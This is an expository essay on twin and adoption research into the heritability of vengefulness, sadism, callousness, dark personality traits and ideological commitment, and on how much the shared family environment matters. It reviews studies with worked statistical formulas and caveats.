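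A simple formula helps to separate the motives. Suppose that a person choosing what to do gives some weight, *w*, to what happens to someone else:

value of a choice = own gain + w × other person's gain

A kind person's *w* is positive. A callous person's is close to zero, so they will hurt others for personal gain but not otherwise. A vengeful or cruel person has a negative *w*, so they count another person's loss as a gain. If *w* is −0.3, paying $1 to make someone lose $5 is worth −1 + (−0.3 × −5) = 0.50, so the person will do it, while someone with a *w* of zero won't. Vengeful people have a negative *w* only toward those who have wronged them, while cruel people may have one toward anybody. A direct measure of either motive must be able to detect a negative *w*.

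### Direct tests of vengefulness

The ultimatum game can do this. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a receiver, and if the receiver refuses, neither player gets anything. Yong explains in *Genes affect our likelihood to punish unfair play* that a receiver who cared only about money would take any offer, but that receivers almost always reject offers below 10 percent. Someone who turns down $1 out of $10 gives up $1 to make the proposer lose $9. In the formula, that makes sense only if *w* is below −1/9.

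Björn Wallace and colleagues (2007) had more than 320 pairs of Swedish twins play the ultimatum game for real money, once in each role, with random partners. Genetic differences accounted for 42 percent of the variation in how receivers responded to unfair offers, and the shared environment for very little. Cesarini, who also worked on this study, and other colleagues found at most half that genetic contribution for trusting and giving. A much smaller brain-imaging experiment with young Chinese twins yielded heritability estimates of 24 to 35 percent for rejecting unfair offers.

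If additive genetic effects explained 42 percent of the variation in the Swedish study, fraternal twins should have correlated at about 0.21. But Cesarini told Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* that a fraternal twin's behavior did not predict the other twin's at all. Non-additive genetic effects or chance could produce that pattern. Identical twins were clearly more alike than fraternal twins, but the additive model behind the 42 percent estimate fits the fraternal twins' results poorly.

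We also don't know whether the players wanted revenge. The economist Ernst Fehr told Scientific American that the result was the first to show that altruistic punishment is heritable. Altruistic punishment means paying to punish people who break a social norm, which benefits everyone who deals with them later. A receiver might refuse $1 to enforce a norm, to get back at the proposer, or because they can't stand ending up with less than someone else. The refusal looks the same in each case because the person who received the low offer is also the one who punishes it.

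The Competitive Reaction Time Task measures something closer to plain retaliation. Participants believe they are racing an opponent to press a button, and the winner of each round decides how loud a noise the loser hears. The supposed opponent chooses louder and louder noises, and researchers record how the participant responds. Among 478 adult twins who did this task, genes explained none of the variation in aggression. The shared environment explained 45 percent of the differences in how aggressive people were at the start, and the nonshared environment explained the other 55 percent. The nonshared environment explained all of the differences in how much their aggression rose as the provocation increased.

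Taken at face value, this means that the urge to hit back depends entirely on things that siblings don't have in common. But a change between two scores is a noisy quantity, because it contains the errors of both. If the two scores are equally reliable and equally spread out, then:

reliability of the change = (reliability of each score − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

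With a reliability of 0.7 for each score and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the reliability of the change is only 0.4. As in the one-off games, that much noise would reduce a heritability of 0.50 to a measured 0.20, which a study with about 240 pairs could easily miss. The estimate of 45 percent for the shared environment is also uncertain because the sample is small. But an older and very small study also found no genetic influence on observed aggression. Observers rated children's attacks on an inflatable doll, and identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins. On personality questionnaires about aggression, identical twins usually are more alike.

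Lindon Eaves, a geneticist at Virginia Commonwealth University, studied vengefulness itself, using a sample of 2,224 school-age twins and 2,844 mothers of twins. The Campaign for Forgiveness announced the results ahead of a conference. *Scientific study of twins shows forgiveness has genetic component* (2003) describes forgiveness and vengefulness as "partly genetic" and spirituality as shaped by the family environment. The announcement gave no percentages, and no journal article with the full results seems to have followed. Since almost every human trait is partly genetic, the announcement adds little except that family influence was apparently weaker for vengefulness than for spirituality.

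### Anger at injustice

Researchers have better data on a related trait, justice sensitivity, which is how readily people notice unfairness and how strongly they react to it. Questionnaires measure it from the perspectives of the victim, observer, beneficiary, and perpetrator of an injustice. Sensitivity as a victim is the closest of these to vengefulness. Respondents are asked, for example, whether it makes them angry when others are undeservingly better off. This is only a stand-in for vengefulness, because people can feel such anger without wanting to hurt anyone.

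*Heritability of Justice Sensitivity* reports on a study of 244 pairs of Chinese twins, which measured sensitivity to injustice against oneself and three kinds of sensitivity to injustice against others. Heritability was between 21 and 33 percent for the four kinds, and the nonshared environment and measurement error accounted for the rest. The three kinds of sensitivity to injustice against others had genetic correlations of 0.50 to 0.65 with one another, where 0 means no overlap in genetic influences and 1 means complete overlap. None of the three had a significant genetic correlation with sensitivity to injustice against oneself.

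So people who are quick to resent their own mistreatment don't seem to have inherited a general concern for justice. But 244 pairs is a small sample for estimating a genetic correlation, and opposing influences can hide a link. Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues found signs of such opposing influences in 610 pairs of Norwegian twins with an average age of 65 (*Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations to be morally principled*, 2022). Applying the twin formulas to their correlations gives heritabilities of 0.20 to 0.40 for the four kinds of sensitivity and shared-environment estimates of at most 0.06, much like the results from China.

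Eftedal and colleagues then tested whether a few underlying traits could explain the pattern of answers. Their best model had two main traits. One, which they call principled justice sensitivity, makes people more sensitive to all injustices. The other, opportunistic justice sensitivity, makes people more sensitive to injustices against themselves and less sensitive to those they commit or profit from. The first trait makes the correlation between people's sensitivity as victims and as perpetrators more positive, and the second makes it more negative. In this sample the correlation was only 0.08.

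The principled trait had a heritability of 0.45 and the opportunistic one 0.69. These figures are higher than those for the questionnaire scores because they describe underlying traits, estimated from what the answers have in common. Influences shared across the answers explained, on average, only 40 percent of the variation in each answer, so the 0.69 does not mean that 69 percent of the variation in how self-servingly people talk about justice is genetic.

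Opportunism had a genetic correlation of −0.46 with altruism and 0.40 with a preference for some groups dominating others. Principled sensitivity, the tendency to get angry at injustice on everyone's behalf, had almost no correlation with altruism, as measured by people's reports of giving blood or money. The altruism scale had only five questions and low reliability, so the study may have missed a modest link.

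### Nobody has measured the heritability of sadism

The review *Sadism: A narrative review of an elusive construct* defines sadism as a tendency to take pleasure in other people's physical or psychological suffering, from embarrassment to torture and murder. Some researchers would also include people who are cruel because they want power over others. The review uses the narrower definition, partly because someone who wants power over a victim may want it for the pleasure it brings.

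Ordinary people differ in this tendency, and it shows in their behavior. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) reports that when volunteers chose among unpleasant jobs, those with high scores on a sadism questionnaire more often chose killing bugs. Participants could also blast an opponent with noise. According to an account of the research by UBC (2013), Buckels and Paulhus's university, some people would even make an extra effort to hurt someone. That effort is good evidence of a negative *w*, since someone who merely didn't care about the victim wouldn't make it.

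A twin study could use the same questionnaires and tasks, but none seems to have done so. Baur, Forsman and colleagues (2016) came closest in *Paraphilic Sexual Interests and Sexually Coercive Behavior*. They asked 5,990 young Finnish twins whether they had ever deliberately used physical pain and become sexually aroused by it, and 141 people, or 2.4 percent, said yes. Baur and colleagues were testing whether such behavior was associated with sexual coercion, and did not estimate its heritability. Their question is also a doubtful measure of cruelty, because 97 of the 141 had also been aroused by receiving pain, and people who enjoy both roles often do so with willing partners.

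### Callousness and other stand-ins

For lack of a better measure, discussions of inherited cruelty usually rely on callous-unemotional traits, meaning little guilt, little empathy and shallow feelings. *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (Viding, Blair and colleagues, 2005) used teachers' ratings of British twins to study the children who scored highest on these traits, roughly the top tenth. About 67 percent of the gap between these children and the average child was associated with genes, and none with the shared environment. The study also found that serious behavior problems had a heritability of 0.81 among children who were also callous and 0.30 among those who were not.

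The estimates are lower for older people. NEJM Clinician reports on 1,912 Swedish twins who rated their own psychopathic traits at age 16 or 17. Callousness, a grandiose and manipulative manner, and impulsiveness were each between 33 and 53 percent heritable. A study of 1,842 adult twins also found psychopathic traits moderately heritable, with a large influence from nonshared environment, and Vernon and colleagues' small study estimated heritability at 0.64. Age may have nothing to do with the difference, because the older groups rated themselves while teachers rated the children, and Viding and colleagues looked only at extreme cases. The findings are also consistent with an effect of upbringing, which *Nature or nurture?* (Dolan, 2022) describes as one route from parents' psychopathy to their children's callousness.

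Tuvblad and colleagues (2019) came a little closer to measuring cruelty by giving 1,016 twins aged 19 to 20 a questionnaire with a Meanness scale. Some statements on the scale are about enjoying pushing people around, which goes beyond indifference. Meanness was partly heritable, but the scale combines answers about enjoyment and lack of feeling into one score, so the result doesn't show whether the enjoyment itself is heritable.

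Callousness is a poor proxy for cruelty because callousness questionnaires don't distinguish indifference to other people's suffering (*w* = 0) from a desire for it (*w* < 0). A landlord who evicts a sick tenant to raise the rent and one who does it to watch the tenant cry may both agree that other people's feelings don't bother them. But if the eviction lost them money, only the second would still have a reason to do it. Someone can also be cruel without being callous in the sense of failing to notice suffering, since a sadist has to notice it to enjoy it.

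Callousness and sadism tend to occur together. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* describes research in which emotionally detached people were among the most likely to enjoy cruelty. In three studies covered by the sadism review, sadism correlated with psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism at between 0.29 and 0.61. But we can infer very little about heritability from correlations of that size. Suppose that callousness has a heritability of 0.60 and correlates with sadism at 0.50. Callousness then accounts for 0.50², or 25 percent, of the variation in sadism. If that shared variation is as heritable as callousness itself, it contributes 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 to the heritability of sadism. The remaining 75 percent of the variation could be entirely genetic or not genetic at all, so the heritability of sadism could be anywhere from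 0.15 to 0.90.

### Antisocial behavior and crime

Antisocial behavior is an even less direct measure of vengefulness and cruelty, but researchers have studied it in adopted people as well as twins. Rhee and Waldman (2002), in *Genetic and environmental influences on antisocial behavior*, pooled 51 twin and adoption studies. Additive genetic effects accounted for 32 percent of the variation, non-additive genetic effects for 9 percent, the shared environment for 16 percent and the nonshared environment for 43 percent. The genetic total of 41 percent is a little below the average for human traits. Shared environmental effects are larger than in most adult personality research, perhaps because siblings can lead each other into trouble and live in the same neighborhood.

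The best-known adoption study avoids questionnaires altogether. Mednick, Gabrielli and Hutchings (1984), in *Genetic influences in criminal convictions*, compared the court records of more than 14,000 Danish adoptees with those of their biological and adoptive parents. Among adopted sons, the share with a conviction was:

| Parents with a conviction | Adopted sons convicted |
|---|---|
| Neither biological nor adoptive | 13.5% |
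| Adoptive only | 14.7% |
| Biological only | 20.0% |
| Both | 24.5% |

Adopted sons with a convicted biological parent but no convicted adoptive parent were about one and a half times as likely to have a conviction as those with no convicted parent of either kind. Having only a convicted adoptive parent made little difference. Four out of five sons in the first group still had no conviction.

The link held for property crimes but not for violent ones, which are more relevant to cruelty. Violent convictions were rarer, so the study had less chance of detecting a link for them. *A Swedish national adoption study of criminality* (Kendler, Lönn and colleagues, 2014) used more recent records for about 18,000 adoptees. Those with a convicted biological parent had about 50% higher odds of being convicted themselves. The genetic risks for violent and nonviolent crime were partly separate, so some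 of what adoptees inherited was specific to violence. But people are violent out of fear, anger, drunkenness and greed as well as cruelty, and court records seldom distinguish between these.

| What researchers measured | Motive it bears on | Genes | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting unfair offers, Wallace and colleagues | Vengefulness, though other motives fit | 0.42 | Very small |
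| Rise in aggression under provocation | Vengefulness | 0 | 0 |
| Justice sensitivity, 244 Chinese pairs | Stand-in for vengefulness | 0.21–0.33 | 0 |
| Enjoyment of suffering | Cruelty | No estimate | No estimate |
| Extreme callousness at age 7, Viding and colleagues | Stand-in for cruelty | 0.67 | 0 |
| Psychopathic traits at 16–17, self-rated | Stand-in for cruelty | 0.33–0.53 | – |
| Antisocial behavior, Rhee and Waldman | Distant stand-in for both | 0.41 | 0.16 |

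### A common core of dark traits?

The stand-ins would be more useful if all malicious and selfish traits came from one source, as some psychologists think they do. People who score high on one dark trait, such as psychopathy, spite or sadism, tend to score high on the others, much as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on other kinds. In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that a single disposition, which they call D, produces this pattern. In their view, each dark trait is D combined with other characteristics, such as impulsiveness in the case of psychopathy.

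University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* defines D as a general tendency to maximize one's own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", together with beliefs that justify doing so. The definition covers both people with a *w* of zero and people with a negative *w*. Grouping them together may be right if the same people tend to have both attitudes, but it means a high D score doesn't show which one a person has.

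Critics doubt that D is new. Volmer, Koch and Wolff (2019) mention the objection that the three Dark Triad traits share little more than a low score on Honesty-Humility, one of the HEXACO traits. Defenders of D replied in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and Honesty-Humility* that D and Honesty-Humility differ in both theory and data. In *The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences*, Hilbig, Thielmann and colleagues compared how well D and 58 other traits explain the way people weigh their own interests against those of others. If the critics are right, the best available guess for the heritability of what the dark traits share is Veselka and colleagues' figure of 0.35 for Honesty-Humility.

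Correlated traits need not have genes in common. When the shared environment plays no part, the correlation between two traits has two sources:

correlation = √(A₁ × A₂) × genetic correlation + √(E₁ × E₂) × nonshared environmental correlation

Two dark traits that each have A = 0.50 and E = 0.50 will correlate at 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 if their genetic correlation is 0.60 and their environmental correlation is 0.20. Genes then account for three quarters of the correlation between the traits. The traits could also correlate at 0.40 with no genetic overlap if their environmental correlation were 0.80.

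Twin data support some genetic overlap within psychopathy. Among the Swedish adolescents, a strongly heritable general factor connected callousness, manipulativeness and impulsiveness, though some genetic effects were specific to single dimensions. For the wider set of dark traits, the evidence is indirect and mixed. *Trait Emotional Intelligence and the Dark Triad Traits of Personality* (Petrides, Vernon and colleagues, 2011) found that the Dark Triad traits correlate with people's view of their own emotional abilities mainly because of shared genes. But *Survival of the Scheming* (Onley, Veselka and colleagues, 2013) found that mental toughness, the ability to cope under pressure, was connected to psychopathy through genes and to narcissism through the nonshared environment.

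Psychopathy and narcissism were connected to mental toughness in different ways, which we wouldn't expect if one core disposition, D, were all that mattered. A defender of D can answer that the difference comes from what each trait adds to D: narcissists are confident, and confidence helps under pressure. That is reasonable, but it implies that a good part of each dark trait lies outside the core. For sadism and spite, the two traits that require a negative *w*, there seem to be no twin data on how large that part is or whether it is heritable. A child could inherit a strong tendency to disregard other people without ever coming to enjoy hurting them.

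## Do genes shape which ideology people hold, or how strongly they hold it?

People also do terrible things out of conviction. An inquisitor who believes torture saves souls may take no pleasure in it, and he might not score high on a questionnaire about callousness or sadism.

Researchers can measure three parts of an ideological commitment separately. The label is the party or church a person belongs to. The position is where their opinions fall on a scale, such as left to right. The strength is how much the commitment matters to them. Two sisters might both be Democrats with the same moderate opinions but differ in strength, so that one canvasses every weekend and the other rarely votes.

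### Parties and churches

Most children share their parents' religious label. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, 82 percent of American Protestant parents had teenagers who also called themselves Protestant. The figures were 81 percent for Catholic parents and 86 percent for parents with no religion. Parents give their children both genes and an upbringing, so this match doesn't by itself show that upbringing is responsible.

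Twin research suggests that genes mostly shape how strongly people hold an ideology, rather than which one they hold. *The Heritability of Partisan Attachment* (Settle, Dawes and Fowler, 2009) summarizes earlier work showing that how religious people are is strongly heritable, but which denomination they belong to is not. Similarly, several teams had traced differences in political party mainly to the environment, and the political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing found in 2005 that the heritability of party choice was low.

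Settle and colleagues collected their own data at Twins Days, an annual festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, where 353 pairs of adult twins placed themselves on a seven-point scale of party identification. For direction, from Democrat to Republican, the estimates were A = 0.30, C = 0.37 and E = 0.33. But only 75 of the pairs were fraternal, so the margins of error were very wide, from 0 to 0.71 for A and from 0 to 0.68 for C. A model with no genetic influence fitted the answers about as well as a model with no influence from the home. The festival data show that party identification runs in families, but the evidence that upbringing is the reason comes from the earlier research.

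Genes can still affect party choice indirectly. They seem to have a modest influence on how people vote, perhaps mostly by shaping their political opinions. Someone who inherits a liking for tradition, for example, will probably find a conservative party more appealing. But parties and their positions vary between countries and decades, so Settle and colleagues see little reason to expect a genetic basis for attachment to any particular party.

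### Left, right and authoritarian

Researchers usually measure a person's position by asking for opinions on a long list of subjects and adding up the answers. Such surveys have asked twins about the death penalty, abortion, nudist camps and pajama parties. For total scores on one widely used conservatism scale, *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites heritabilities of 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women from a large American study of twins and their relatives. It also cites 0.56 from twins raised apart.

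The broadest analysis pooled more than 12,000 pairs of twins from nine studies in five democracies, covering four decades. Genes contributed to political ideology in every population and period, and on every measure except a question that used the phrase "Left–Right". This may be because people have to learn what "left" and "right" mean in their own country before they can place themselves.

Political knowledge seems to affect how heritable ideology is. PsyPost's *New research indicates political knowledge facilitates the expression of innate ideological predispositions* describes how Kalmoe and Johnson quizzed 577 American twins on basic facts, such as which party is more conservative. Ideological views were highly heritable among the twins who knew the most and significantly less so among those who knew the least. Kalmoe argues that people need political knowledge to turn general tendencies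 into specific views. People who know little may also guess more, adding noise that lowers the heritability estimate, as noise does in one-off money games.

Any genetic influence on a specific opinion, such as one about pajama parties, is indirect. In the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account, which *Great minds think different* summarizes, genes affect temperament, temperament leads people into different lives, and some ideologies suit those lives better than others.

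Two other scales measure something closer to the kinds of commitment that lead people to hurt outsiders. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience, convention and collective security over social change. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. Both predict prejudice and willingness to take part in persecution. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates for both from Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71, including 708 complete pairs. The estimates were A = 0.32, C = 0.30 and E = 0.37 for authoritarianism, and A = 0.30, C = 0.02 and E = 0.68 for social dominance.

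A shared-environment estimate of 0.30 is surprisingly high for people who had probably left their parents' homes about forty years earlier. It implies that growing up in a home one standard deviation above average in whatever promotes authoritarianism raises a person's score by √0.30, or about 0.55 of a standard deviation, for most of their life. Psychologists have long argued that harsh, punitive parents produce authoritarian children and that cold parents produce children who favor dominance. The Norwegian results are compatible with the first idea but hardly with the second. They don't show that harshness matters, since parents might just as well pass on authoritarian beliefs by teaching them kindly.

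Authoritarianism and social dominance had a genetic correlation of 0.74, so largely the same genetic differences affect both. Both also had negative genetic correlations with altruism (−0.44 for authoritarianism and −0.35 for social dominance). The correlations between people's scores were much weaker, at −0.15 and −0.07, and the five-question altruism scale was unreliable. Still, the results suggest that political outlook and altruism share some genetic influences.

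### Couples with the same politics

Part of the 0.30 for authoritarianism may actually be genetic. The twin formulas assume that parents are no more alike in the relevant genes than two random people, but people tend to choose partners who resemble them (assortative mating). This tendency is extreme in politics. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a meta-analysis which found that partners' political values correlate at 0.58.

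If politically similar parents are also genetically similar, their fraternal twins have more than half of the relevant varying genes in common. Identical twins already have nearly all of them in common, so their resemblance has little room to grow. Suppose that *m* is the correlation between the parents' genetic values for the trait, and that people have been choosing partners this way for several generations. The fraternal correlation is then:

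rDZ = A(1 + m)/2 + C

The usual formulas ignore *m*, so they give:

estimated A = A × (1 − m)

estimated C = C + A × m

Twin studies shift an amount equal to A × *m* from the genetic share to the shared environment. If people choose partners for the trait itself, *m* is roughly the correlation between partners multiplied by A. For a political attitude with a true A of 0.50, a true C of zero and a partner correlation of 0.60, *m* is 0.30. A twin study will then estimate A at 0.35 and C at 0.15, so the home appears to matter when it doesn't. Couples are usually much less alike in personality, and with the same true A and a partner correlation of 0.10, the false C would be only 0.025.

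Earlier German research found a correlation of 0.45 between the authoritarianism of twins' mothers and fathers. Applying that figure to the Norwegian estimates raises heritability (A) from 0.32 to about 0.39 and lowers the shared-environment share (C) from 0.30 to about 0.23. This correction is rough and would be smaller if couples become alike by living together, because that doesn't make their genes more similar. Either way, the estimated effect of shared environment remains sizable.

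Kandler and colleagues avoided the problem by studying whole families. They had data on authoritarianism and social dominance from 1,440 German families, including parents and some siblings of the twins, so they could measure how alike the parents were and allow for it. Parents still had a significant non-genetic influence on their children's authoritarianism, but a negligible one on their social dominance, as in Norway.

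After correction for measurement error, about 17 percent of the variation in authoritarianism came from a correlation between genes and upbringing. Authoritarian parents tend both to pass on genes that favor authoritarianism and to raise their children in homes that encourage it, so this share can't be attributed to genes or upbringing alone.

In the German families, some of the shared environment also had nothing to do with parents. For both traits, twins shared environmental influences that their other siblings did not. Twins are the same age, so they may have the same friends, and they may persuade each other. An ordinary twin study counts all these influences as C.

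### What adopted children get from their parents

Adoption studies also avoid the problem of assortative mating, because genetic similarity between adoptive parents can't make an adopted child resemble them. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. Parents and children completed scales for seven attitudes: political orientation, authoritarianism, egalitarianism, retribution, religiousness, social liberalism and economic liberalism.

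For most of the seven, parents influenced their children through both genes and upbringing. The influence of upbringing was largest for political orientation and egalitarianism, and that of genes was largest for religiousness and social liberalism. Parents' attitudes correlated strongly with those of their grown children in both kinds of family. An earlier adoption study had found that the home influenced conservatism and religiousness at ages 12 to 15, but those children were still living with their parents. The newer results are good evidence that the influence can last well into adulthood.

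The finding for egalitarianism fits poorly with the Norwegian estimate of 0.02 for social dominance, which is nearly the opposite of egalitarianism. The two samples come from different countries and answered different questions. The Norwegian estimate's margin of error also extends up to 0.16, which would be a noticeable effect of the home. Selective placement could have exaggerated the influence of adoptive parents if agencies tended to choose families who resembled the birth parents. But it would be odd for this to produce a strong resemblance in political orientation, where genes seem to matter less, without producing at least as much in religiousness.

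### Genetic influence appears around age 20

The geneticist Lindon Eaves and colleagues compared the conservatism of twins aged 9 to 75. They found only environmental influences before age 20, but after 20, identical twins were significantly more alike than fraternal twins. A 2009 study by Peter Hatemi and colleagues found minimal additive genetic influence on overall liberalism or conservatism in adolescents but a substantial influence after 21.

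The usual explanation is that people leave home at about that age. *Great minds think different* argues that young adults have more freedom to find surroundings that suit their inborn tendencies. A young woman with a conservative temperament can choose conservative friends and news, which then make her more conservative. Twin studies count the result as genetic because identical twins tend to make similar choices.

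People also get the vote and learn more about politics at around the age they leave home, and Kalmoe and Johnson's results suggest that knowledge alone could make opinions more heritable. A 14-year-old who doesn't know what the parties stand for can't easily choose the one that suits her temperament. We can't tell these explanations apart just from the age at which the change occurs.

Kandler and colleagues tested whether authoritarianism and social dominance follow the same course. They compared three groups of twins, with average ages of 15, 21 and 27, and predicted that genetic differences would matter more in the older groups. They found no significant increase. For authoritarianism, the environmental influences that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings grew instead, from negligible at 15 to significant in the adult twins. We would expect the opposite if leaving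 home simply weakened whatever twins have in common.

This test is weak, however, because each scale had only four questions and low reliability (0.59 for authoritarianism and 0.50 for social dominance), and each age group contained only a few hundred pairs. The late appearance of genetic influence is therefore fairly well supported for general conservatism but unproven for authoritarianism. The home can also still matter after age 20, since Willoughby and colleagues found parental influence in people over 30 and the Norwegian twins were about 65.

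### How strongly people are committed

To measure strength, Settle and colleagues gave strong Democrats and strong Republicans the same high score. Scores correlated at 0.46 for identical twins and 0.16 for fraternal twins. The estimates were A = 0.46, C = 0.00 and E = 0.54, so growing up in the same home did not make twins in this sample more alike in how strongly partisan they were.

| What researchers measured | Twins | A | C | E |
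|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which party, Settle and colleagues | US adults | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Strength of party attachment, Settle and colleagues | US adults | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Authoritarianism, Kleppesto and colleagues | Norway, ages 56–71 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Social dominance, Kleppesto and colleagues | Norway, ages 56–71 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

The contrast between strength and choice of party is less certain than it looks in the table. The heritability of strength could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.57, a range entirely within the one for choice of party, and shared environment could account for as much as 0.37 of the variance in strength. The festival sample had too few fraternal twins to establish the contrast by itself. The contrast is more convincing because Hatemi had found nearly identical results for partisan strength in data collected almost twenty years earlier, and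 because research on religion shows the same difference between devotion and denomination.

Other signs of commitment are about as heritable. Estimates for interest in politics range from 0.40 to 0.62 in samples from the United States, Canada, Denmark and Sweden. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* found that genes explained up to almost half of the variation in political interest and participation in a representative sample of German twin families. Genes also accounted for 47 percent of the variation in twins' interest in religious activities such as attending services, and 41 percent of the variation in their interest in religious occupations such as priest or missionary.

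Few people are committed enough to politics to run for office. Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, studied candidacy among Swedish adoptees. About 2.3 percent of people in the study had been candidates, compared with about 5 percent of adoptees with a biological parent who had run, according to PsyPost's *New study finds evidence that political ambition can be genetically inherited*. Oskarsson concluded that parents pass on political ambition both socially and genetically. Adoption research on American families suggests that what parents pass on before birth matters more for political engagement than what they do afterward.

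If genes gave people a general tendency toward strong commitment, they should also affect how extreme people's opinions are. Settle and colleagues tested this by folding the liberal-conservative scale in the same way, and estimated a heritability of 0.13, which was not significantly different from zero. They had expected a result like this because they regard partisan strength as attachment to a group and ideology as a view of how society should work. On that reading, people inherit some of their tendency to join a side and stay loyal to it, but not a tendency toward extreme views. But the estimate's margin of error extends up to 0.51, and Alford, Funk and Hibbing found a genetic influence on how often people give a definite answer to political questions instead of a neutral one, which is a related trait.

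### Fanaticism

None of these researchers measured fanaticism. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* lists its typical features, including absolute certainty, refusal to compromise, treating doubters as evil and willingness to use violence. Someone who has voted for the same party all her life can get the highest score for partisan strength without having any of these features. Authoritarianism scales come closer because they cover obedience and hostility to dissent, but a person can value obedience and still be open to persuasion.

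Fanatics are also rare, and what causes ordinary differences in a population may not cause extreme cases. Someone might become a fanatic because of a strong inherited need to belong, or because a recruiter found them at a bad time. We can infer almost nothing about which route is more common from a heritability of 0.46 for party loyalty, measured at a festival in Ohio.

### What depends on surroundings

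Broadly, the evidence suggests that people get much of the content of a commitment, especially its label, from their surroundings, while the childhood home has little to do with how strongly they hold it. But genes also affect where people fall on attitude scales, and social liberalism was one of the two most heritable attitudes in the adoption study. Genes do not fully explain strength either, since about half of the variation in partisan strength comes from the nonshared environment and measurement error. An identical twin of a devoted activist may therefore care much less about politics.

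Twin and adoption studies also understate how much the content of people's beliefs depends on their surroundings. C covers only differences between the homes in a study, which are usually in one country at one time. A devout Catholic from Ireland would very probably have been a Muslim if a family in Iran had adopted her at birth, but a study of Irish twins would not detect this, because all the twins grew up in Ireland.

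Her devotion is harder to predict. Religiousness is strongly heritable within the countries researchers have studied, which suggests that she might have been devout as a Muslim too, but we can't infer from heritability in one country what would happen in another. Some more direct evidence comes from voters who switched parties between elections. Settle and colleagues cite research from the 1970s in which switchers who had been strongly attached to their old party were more likely than others to become strongly attached to the new one.

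## Why does growing up in the same home matter so little, and when does it matter?

Parents usually pass on their church and often their political party, but for generosity, honesty and callousness, most estimates of the share of variation due to shared environment (C) are close to zero by adulthood. Byrnes explains that if you want to guess how anxious or happy someone adopted at birth is as an adult, it barely helps to know whether their adoptive parents divorced, took drugs or paid for private school. If any of these things had a large and consistent effect on adult personality, adoptive siblings would grow up alike, because they usually go through them together.

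An influence can be worth having even if it barely helps predict people's scores. If C is 0.05, knowing one adoptive sibling's score reduces the typical error in guessing the other's by about a tenth of one percent. But a home one standard deviation better than average still shifts a child's score by 0.22 of a standard deviation. Suppose the trait is callousness and the most callous 2 percent of people do most of the harm. If everyone's score fell by 0.22 of a standard deviation, only a little over 1 percent of people would remain above the same threshold.

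C also depends on which homes the people in a study grew up in. In *Nature, nurture and nonshared environment in cognitive development*, Plomin and Kawakami write that parents can certainly affect their children's minds, but twin and adoption studies measure whether the existing differences between parents do so. These samples rarely include neglected or abused children.

### Adoptive homes are better than average

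Adoption agencies screen applicants, so few adopted children grow up in the worst homes. In *Implications of the restricted range of family environments for estimates of heritability*, Stoolmiller (1999) thought this could explain why correlations between adoptive siblings suggested that the family doesn't matter for IQ and antisocial behavior, even though comparisons between groups of children raised in different circumstances suggested that it does. For example, children adopted from poor countries by families in rich ones have higher IQs as adults than they would otherwise have had, even though adoptive siblings within rich countries hardly resemble each other in IQ as adults.

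Stoolmiller estimated that adoptive homes vary about 67 percent less than homes in general, as if they all came from the better half. If *k* is the fraction of the normal variance between homes that remains, and nothing else changes, then:

estimated C = kC / (kC + 1 − C)

If family environments vary only a third as much among adoptive families as in the general population (in terms of variance), an adoption study would estimate the shared environment's contribution at 12% of the variance when the true figure is 30%, and at 25% when it is 50%. Stoolmiller concluded that the shared environment could account for as much as half of the variance in IQ.

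This correction barely changes estimates that are already near zero. An adoptive-sibling correlation of 0.02 corresponds to a true C of only 0.06. So a narrow range of homes can make a moderate influence look small, but it can't explain why grown adoptive siblings are barely alike, unless the harm comes mainly from the kinds of home that adoption agencies reject.

The 67 percent figure is also probably too high. Stoolmiller had little direct evidence and mostly compared published scores for adoptive families with scores for other families from separate studies and test manuals. Other researchers later used the same measures on 409 adoptive and 208 non-adoptive families. Among the adoptive families, the variance was 41 percent lower for parents' problems with self-control, such as addiction and antisocial behavior, and 18 percent lower for socioeconomic status. They found little sign of a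 narrower range in family climate, parents' depression or the children's exposure to badly behaved friends. Correcting for the narrower range did not change the adoptive siblings' correlations for delinquency, drug use or IQ. But the non-adoptive families had also agreed to take part in research, so the worst homes were probably missing from both groups.

### Romanian orphanages

Some children have grown up in conditions far worse than any in an ordinary twin or adoption sample. In the mid-1990s, British researchers began following 165 children who had spent between 1 and 43 months in severe deprivation in Romanian institutions before UK families adopted them. The researchers compared them with 52 children adopted within the UK.

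Children who had spent less than six months in an institution were at no greater risk of later difficulties than the British adoptees. The 101 who had spent six months or more there were much worse off. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that 26 of them had a pattern resembling autism as children. As young adults, those who had stayed longest were more prone to depression and anxiety. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* traces this to their early developmental problems, which later made it harder to find work and keep friends.

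Nobody assigned the children to long or short stays at random, but few other explanations could produce such a sharp change around six months. The change also shows why a correction like Stoolmiller's can fail. It assumes that each step down in the quality of a home does about the same harm, but these children seem to have tolerated a few months of severe deprivation and suffered badly when it lasted longer.

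Most of these effects concern attention, mood and social understanding rather than motives such as kindness or cruelty. The closest to a motive is disinhibited social engagement, in which a child is too willing to approach strangers and go off with them. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events on mental health* treats it, along with autism, as a specific result of early deprivation.

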